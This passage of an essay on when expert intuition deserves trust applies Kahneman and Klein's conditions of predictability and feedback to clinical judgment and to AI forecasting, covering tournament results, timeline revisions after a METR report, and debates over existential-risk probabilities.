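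Larrick and Feiler note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. Even then, knowing the outcomes may not be enough to improve judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled experiments in which people learned to predict an outcome from several cues. They found no evidence that telling people the outcomes improved their judgment, but telling them how the cues were related to the outcome did improve it. This favours trusting an expert who was explicitly taught which signs matter, such as a nurse taught with the cues that the researchers drew out of her colleagues.

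The proliferation specialists are an awkward case for the feedback condition, because nobody gets quick feedback on 25-year forecasts. They judged about one country a minute, which is too fast to reason through each answer at length. Presumably they had learned the causes of proliferation by studying past cases. If so, knowing the causes of an event can sometimes make up for a lack of practice at forecasting it, and an expert who fails the feedback condition deserves some doubt but may still have something to offer.

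### How much each condition matters

The equation that Goldberg used on the clinical psychologists shows how the two conditions combine. It comes from the lens model, which began with the psychologist Egon Brunswik. As the Brunswik Society (2025) explains, the model treats the environment and the person symmetrically. On one side is the relation between the cues and the real outcome, and on the other is the relation between the same cues and the person's judgment. Leaving out any skill that a weighted sum of the cues can't capture, the equation is:

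accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

The table works this through for two settings, with invented values.

| | Predictable setting | Poor setting |
|---|---|---|
| Match to the true weights (G) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Predictability (Rₑ) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Accuracy of a formula that copies the judge (G × Rₑ) | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Accuracy of the best formula (Rₑ) | 0.90 | 0.30 |

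In the poor setting, even a judge with perfect weights and perfect consistency could reach only 0.30. The better judge from the predictable setting would score 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.24 there. Training can nearly double the weaker judge's accuracy, but can't raise it above the environment's limit.

In the example, people also judge less skilfully in unpredictable settings, but the evidence for that is mixed. Across 259 settings from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found almost no correlation between predictability and either the match or the consistency. In field studies, people were more consistent when the environment was more predictable, but they did not match the true weights significantly better. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers a slightly different set of studies and also concludes that people can perform their part of the task about equally well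 in noisy and predictable settings. An unpredictable environment may reduce accuracy mainly by limiting how accurate anyone can be.

A predictable environment does not guarantee good judgment either. In the pooled studies, accuracy correlated 0.77 with how closely people's weights matched the true weights, and only 0.40 with predictability. People who started as experts were more consistent than novices once the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks, but they were no more accurate. Most of these studies took place in laboratories, though, and many used only two or three cues, so they are a poor test of what nurses or fire commanders know.

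### Ignore how confident the expert sounds

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked the price of the ball, nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get this wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Checking takes a few seconds, but many people don't bother because the wrong answer feels good enough.

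People's confidence in a judgment depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, and much less on how good it is. Suppose three colleagues tell a fund manager that a company is about to grow, and all three read it in the same newsletter. She feels sure because their reports agree, but she has only one piece of evidence, which may be poor. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman recommended asking whether information comes from several sources or from one source repeated in different ways.

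Confidence also helps people get promoted. Kahneman and Klein agreed that executives who reach the top are good at making others confident in their judgment, even when there is no strong basis for that confidence. Some have taken risks that reasonable people would have avoided, and been lucky.

An expert's doubts deserve more attention than their confidence. Klein had found that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to give judgments outside their own area. Kahneman and Klein thought that people learn the limits of their expertise when their profession has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. They also thought it was a sign of real expertise to notice when a case fits no familiar pattern. A doctor who finds something odd about a case is worth listening to, even if she can't yet say what it is.

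### What to do when the test fails

One option is to use a formula instead of an expert's intuition. In the studies that Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, formulas rarely did worse than clinicians and were about 10% more accurate on average. Their advantage was clearest in predicting outcomes such as college grades, suicide attempts and the length of psychiatric hospital stays.

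According to Kahneman and Klein, people generally find strong, simple cues if they get enough practice and feedback. Formulas have an advantage when the cues are weak, because statistical analysis can detect weak cues and a formula uses them the same way every time. Formulas also do well in highly predictable environments, where the main danger is a lapse of attention, as with automatic trains at airports.

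Lending is a good candidate for a formula. Few borrowers default, so defaulters are hard to identify, but banks have records of many similar loans and know which ones were repaid. Klein's school stresses that such records are often missing. A formula needs the right variables, a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that will not soon change. It must also be worth the cost, and someone must keep supervising it, although people tend to become less vigilant when they rely on a formula.

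Even without a record of outcomes, one can build a formula that copies the expert, using only the expert's past judgments. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found that such copies generally beat the people they imitated, with no clear sign that the benefit depended on the field or on whether the judge was an expert or a novice. In the invented poor setting, the copy would raise accuracy from 0.13 to 0.18, which is still too low to justify trusting the result.

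Gerd Gigerenzer and his followers object to the assumption that mental shortcuts are second best, and hold that simple rules can do very well under uncertainty. With "take-the-best", for example, a person comparing two options goes by the most reliable cue that distinguishes them and ignores everything else. A complicated formula fitted to a few past cases may pick up accidents in those cases, and a simple rule is less likely to do so. But the person has to know which cue is the most reliable, and Karelaia and Hogarth argue that this takes some expertise. If an expert can state the rule, anyone with suitable records can test it as they would a formula. Otherwise, an outsider still has to ask about the environment and the expert's training.

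Many decisions offer too few similar cases for any formula. For these, Kahneman and Klein both recommended the premortem, Klein's method for finding weaknesses in a plan. Team members hear the plan, then imagine that it was carried out and ended in disaster. Each person spends two minutes writing down why it failed, and then they share their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. People think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise makes it safe to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. Kahneman guessed that a premortem would usually lead a team to adjust its plan rather than abandon it. He and Klein gave good reasons to expect premortems to improve plans, but no evidence from trials that they do.

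Kahneman and Klein disagreed about checklists. Klein told McKinsey Quarterly that he wants his pilot to use one before take-off, but that in complex and ambiguous situations it takes expertise to tell whether the conditions on the list have been met. Kahneman thought people need checklists most in such situations, to protect them from overconfidence. His list for a big decision would cover how people reached their judgments, including where each number came from and whether the leader's opinion had swayed the others. He also suggested that everyone write down a conclusion before the discussion starts, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest. This takes time, and he accepted that people who have to decide at once must follow their intuition.

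## Applying the test to expert forecasts about AI

Three years after Kahneman and Klein's article, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) applied its conditions to forecasts of when AI will match human intelligence. Their paper, *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, combined the conditions with Shanteau's lists in a table of features that help or hinder experts. Experts do well when they repeat a task, get feedback, can break the problem into parts and work where people expect some errors. Forecasting human-level AI clearly had only the last of these advantages. The lack of feedback was the most serious problem. Nobody had built such a machine, so most forecasters relied on untested impressions.

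Armstrong and Sotala then examined 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had not improved the predictions.

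The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be wrong. Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. An AI researcher who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers could count as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

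Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. The data were sparse, but the groups no longer looked alike.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These figures can't show which group was more accurate. People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the first row may reflect who enters the field as much as what they learn there.

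The argument from task conditions still holds, because it never depended on the spreadsheet. The forecasts also still differ widely, even those from the AI researchers in the second row. If two people give dates 50 years apart, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more.

AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's correction, draws a milder conclusion from the same evidence. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that a set of forecasts can be informative even if individual forecasts are wrong by decades. AI resembles the fields in which experts forecast badly, but AI Impacts had not investigated how badly they do in those fields. It guessed that AI forecasts deserve less trust than many other kinds of forecast but may still be fairly informative. It also expected the forecasts to lean early, by around two decades in groups that attract optimists. Averaging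 many forecasts does not remove an error that most of the forecasters share.

### Two different forecasting tasks

Forecasting AI includes tasks too different to pass or fail the test together. Someone who predicts next year's best score on a benchmark, a standard set of problems for evaluating AI systems, learns the answer within a year and can try again. Forecasts of when AI will transform the world, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, may take decades to check, and if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to check them.

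The number of scored questions matters a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives many different events an 80% chance, and wants to know whether about 80% of such events really happen. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of the observed hit rate is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / *n*)

For 100 questions, this comes to 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal serious overconfidence. For five questions, it is about 18 points. If a forecaster gives each of five events an 80% chance but such events happen only 60% of the time, there is still about a one-in-four chance that exactly four will happen and the forecaster will look perfectly calibrated.

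The outcomes of questions about AI are also correlated, since one advance can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, 100 questions provide as much information as about nine independent ones (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9.2), and the standard error rises from 4 points to about 13.

Small probabilities are even harder to check. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1%. With the logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasts, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. An excellent record on ordinary questions is therefore almost no help in judging whether a forecaster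 who gives a 1% chance of extinction should have said one in a million.

### How the scored forecasts turned out

The most elaborate test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues published its results in 2025. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

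By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
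| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but it is hard to tell by how much. They gave the Olympiad outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this assumes the questions were independent, and all four depended on how fast AI would improve. If they amount to a single question, the odds are between 2 and 4 to 1.

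The experts' lead disappeared across the whole set of questions, where superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had nearly the same accuracy. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, so the experts may have been more accurate on AI partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology.

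Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. This is similar to Meehl's finding that simple statistical rules often match or beat expert judgement. The choice of questions favoured the rules somewhat, since many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

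The tournament's short-term results were little help in choosing between long-term forecasts, because participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

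Forecasts in a later survey, which covered a shorter period, were more accurate. The website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The median forecast was too high for a software-fixing test (88% against 80.9%) and much too low for a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%).

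The forecasters did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory than on benchmarks, which suggests that predicting what people will do with the technology takes a different skill. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

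Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. One reason may be that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what they mean. Someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what workers do can predict rapid progress on them and still expect automating work to take decades.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth wave, which for the first time repeated a question from the first wave, held in the summer of 2025. Repeating a question shows who has changed their mind, but nobody can tell who was right until the outcome is known. The eighth wave also asked about the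 arrival of AGI and about near-term progress on a benchmark from METR, the organisation that tests AI systems. The benchmark questions will provide a record of forecasters' accuracy much sooner than the AGI questions.

AI systems can now make such forecasts too. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds. Like a superforecaster, an AI with an excellent record on one-year questions has no record on questions as distant as 2100.

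### Changing a forecast in response to evidence

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a well-known group of forecasters, publicly changed its mind. The group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent, and had since moved its dates more than once. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, brought forward his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

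Less than three months later, the group made a much larger change to its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this as an AI so good that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

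Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic, described in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). METR spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

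That figure combines a measurement with a judgment. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from a factor of about 1.1 to about 2.5. METR stressed that the 80% was very uncertain. The public version of the report also omits the evidence behind its finding that computing power did not explain the change.

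Lifland and colleagues followed good practice by changing their forecast when important evidence arrived, and they explained their reasoning in enough detail for others to check, but the revision doesn't show that they forecast well. If METR is right, the episode counts against their earlier model, whose most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusion.

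Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded some of the group's older predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. So the scenario was too fast on most of what they could measure, while the August model probably underestimated how much AI would speed up research. Neither error shows whether the new forecast is likely to be too fast or too slow.

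Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that other forecasters also moved their dates after the METR report. If they are all reacting to that one report, their agreement adds little evidence, as with the fund manager's three colleagues.

### How much weight the forecasts deserve

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on anyone's probability that AI will destroy humanity. They draw on Tetlock's research and do not cite Kahneman and Klein, but their argument raises similar problems. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. There is no close precedent for extinction by AI and no reliable theory for predicting it. They therefore consider these probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and nobody can check those feelings against a record.

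The 2022 tournament illustrates their point. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts what they can do, and an unexplained hunch isn't one. They don't object to forecasting AI milestones, because people can build up a record on those, but they warn that exam-style benchmarks are a poor guide to AI's effects on the world. The revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey support that warning.

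If a forecast fails Kahneman and Klein's test, that is a reason to be less certain of it, not to replace it with a later date or a lower risk. Suppose an expert's best guess is that human-level AI will arrive in 20 years, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 years. The chance that it arrives within 10 years is then about 2%. Someone who trusts the expert less might keep the same best guess but double the standard deviation to 10 years. The chance of arrival within 10 years then rises to about 16%, and so does the chance that it takes more than 30 years. Armstrong and Sotala likewise concluded that people should be much more uncertain about any date for AI, whether early or late.

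The same discount applies to sceptics. A superforecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% chance has had no more feedback on extinctions than an AI researcher who says 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters more if they had to choose, arguing that forecasting specialists usually do better than subject experts. The resolved tournament questions don't support that preference, since the two groups did equally well overall and the experts did better on AI.

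Narayanan and Kapoor also think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and they promise to defend this claim in a later essay. A reader replied in the comments that people who reject every estimate of the risk can't be so sure what would raise it. This is a good objection, but it is a weaker one to their view that those who want to restrict people's freedom have to make the case for it. That view is a principle about government, and someone could accept it while thinking the risk is high.

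Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, so forecasts built on explicit models need a different kind of check. When Lifland and colleagues extend a trend in research speed, anyone can examine the data, change an assumption and see how far the forecast date moves. Armstrong and Sotala recommended this approach, and suggested that experts break the problem into parts and make interim predictions to test themselves.

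But forecasters still have to use judgment to choose a model. The methods in the November update gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and the authors had to decide how much weight to give each one. Armstrong and Sotala had noticed a similar problem in older forecasts that tied human-level AI to the growth of computing power. Those forecasts work only if hard work and money are enough to build human-level AI. If it also takes a new idea, the trend can't show when someone will have that idea, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when a major problem will be solved.

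Others cite Kahneman and Klein as a reason to rely on experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Forum AI, judges AI systems' answers on subjects such as health, finance and politics. They argue that important tasks in medical diagnosis, legal reasoning and intelligence analysis may meet the two conditions, so professionals in those fields should set the standards. Interviewers use a version of cognitive task analysis, a method associated with Klein, to question experts about specific AI answers. The company then turns the experts' reasoning into written rules for an automated judge.

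Experts are more likely to do this well than to predict when human-level AI will arrive, because a doctor who assesses medical advice is doing something close to everyday work. The specific task still matters. Shanteau lists both intelligence analysts and court judges as poor performers, and Goldfarb and colleagues say only that some tasks in these fields "may" qualify.

Their first trial was on news reporting. When experts judged whether answers were politically neutral, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automated judge scored 0.86 out of 1 for matching their consensus. The experts mostly agreed, and the software learned to copy them. As with the two psychologists watching the officer candidates at the wall, agreement alone can't show that the experts were right.
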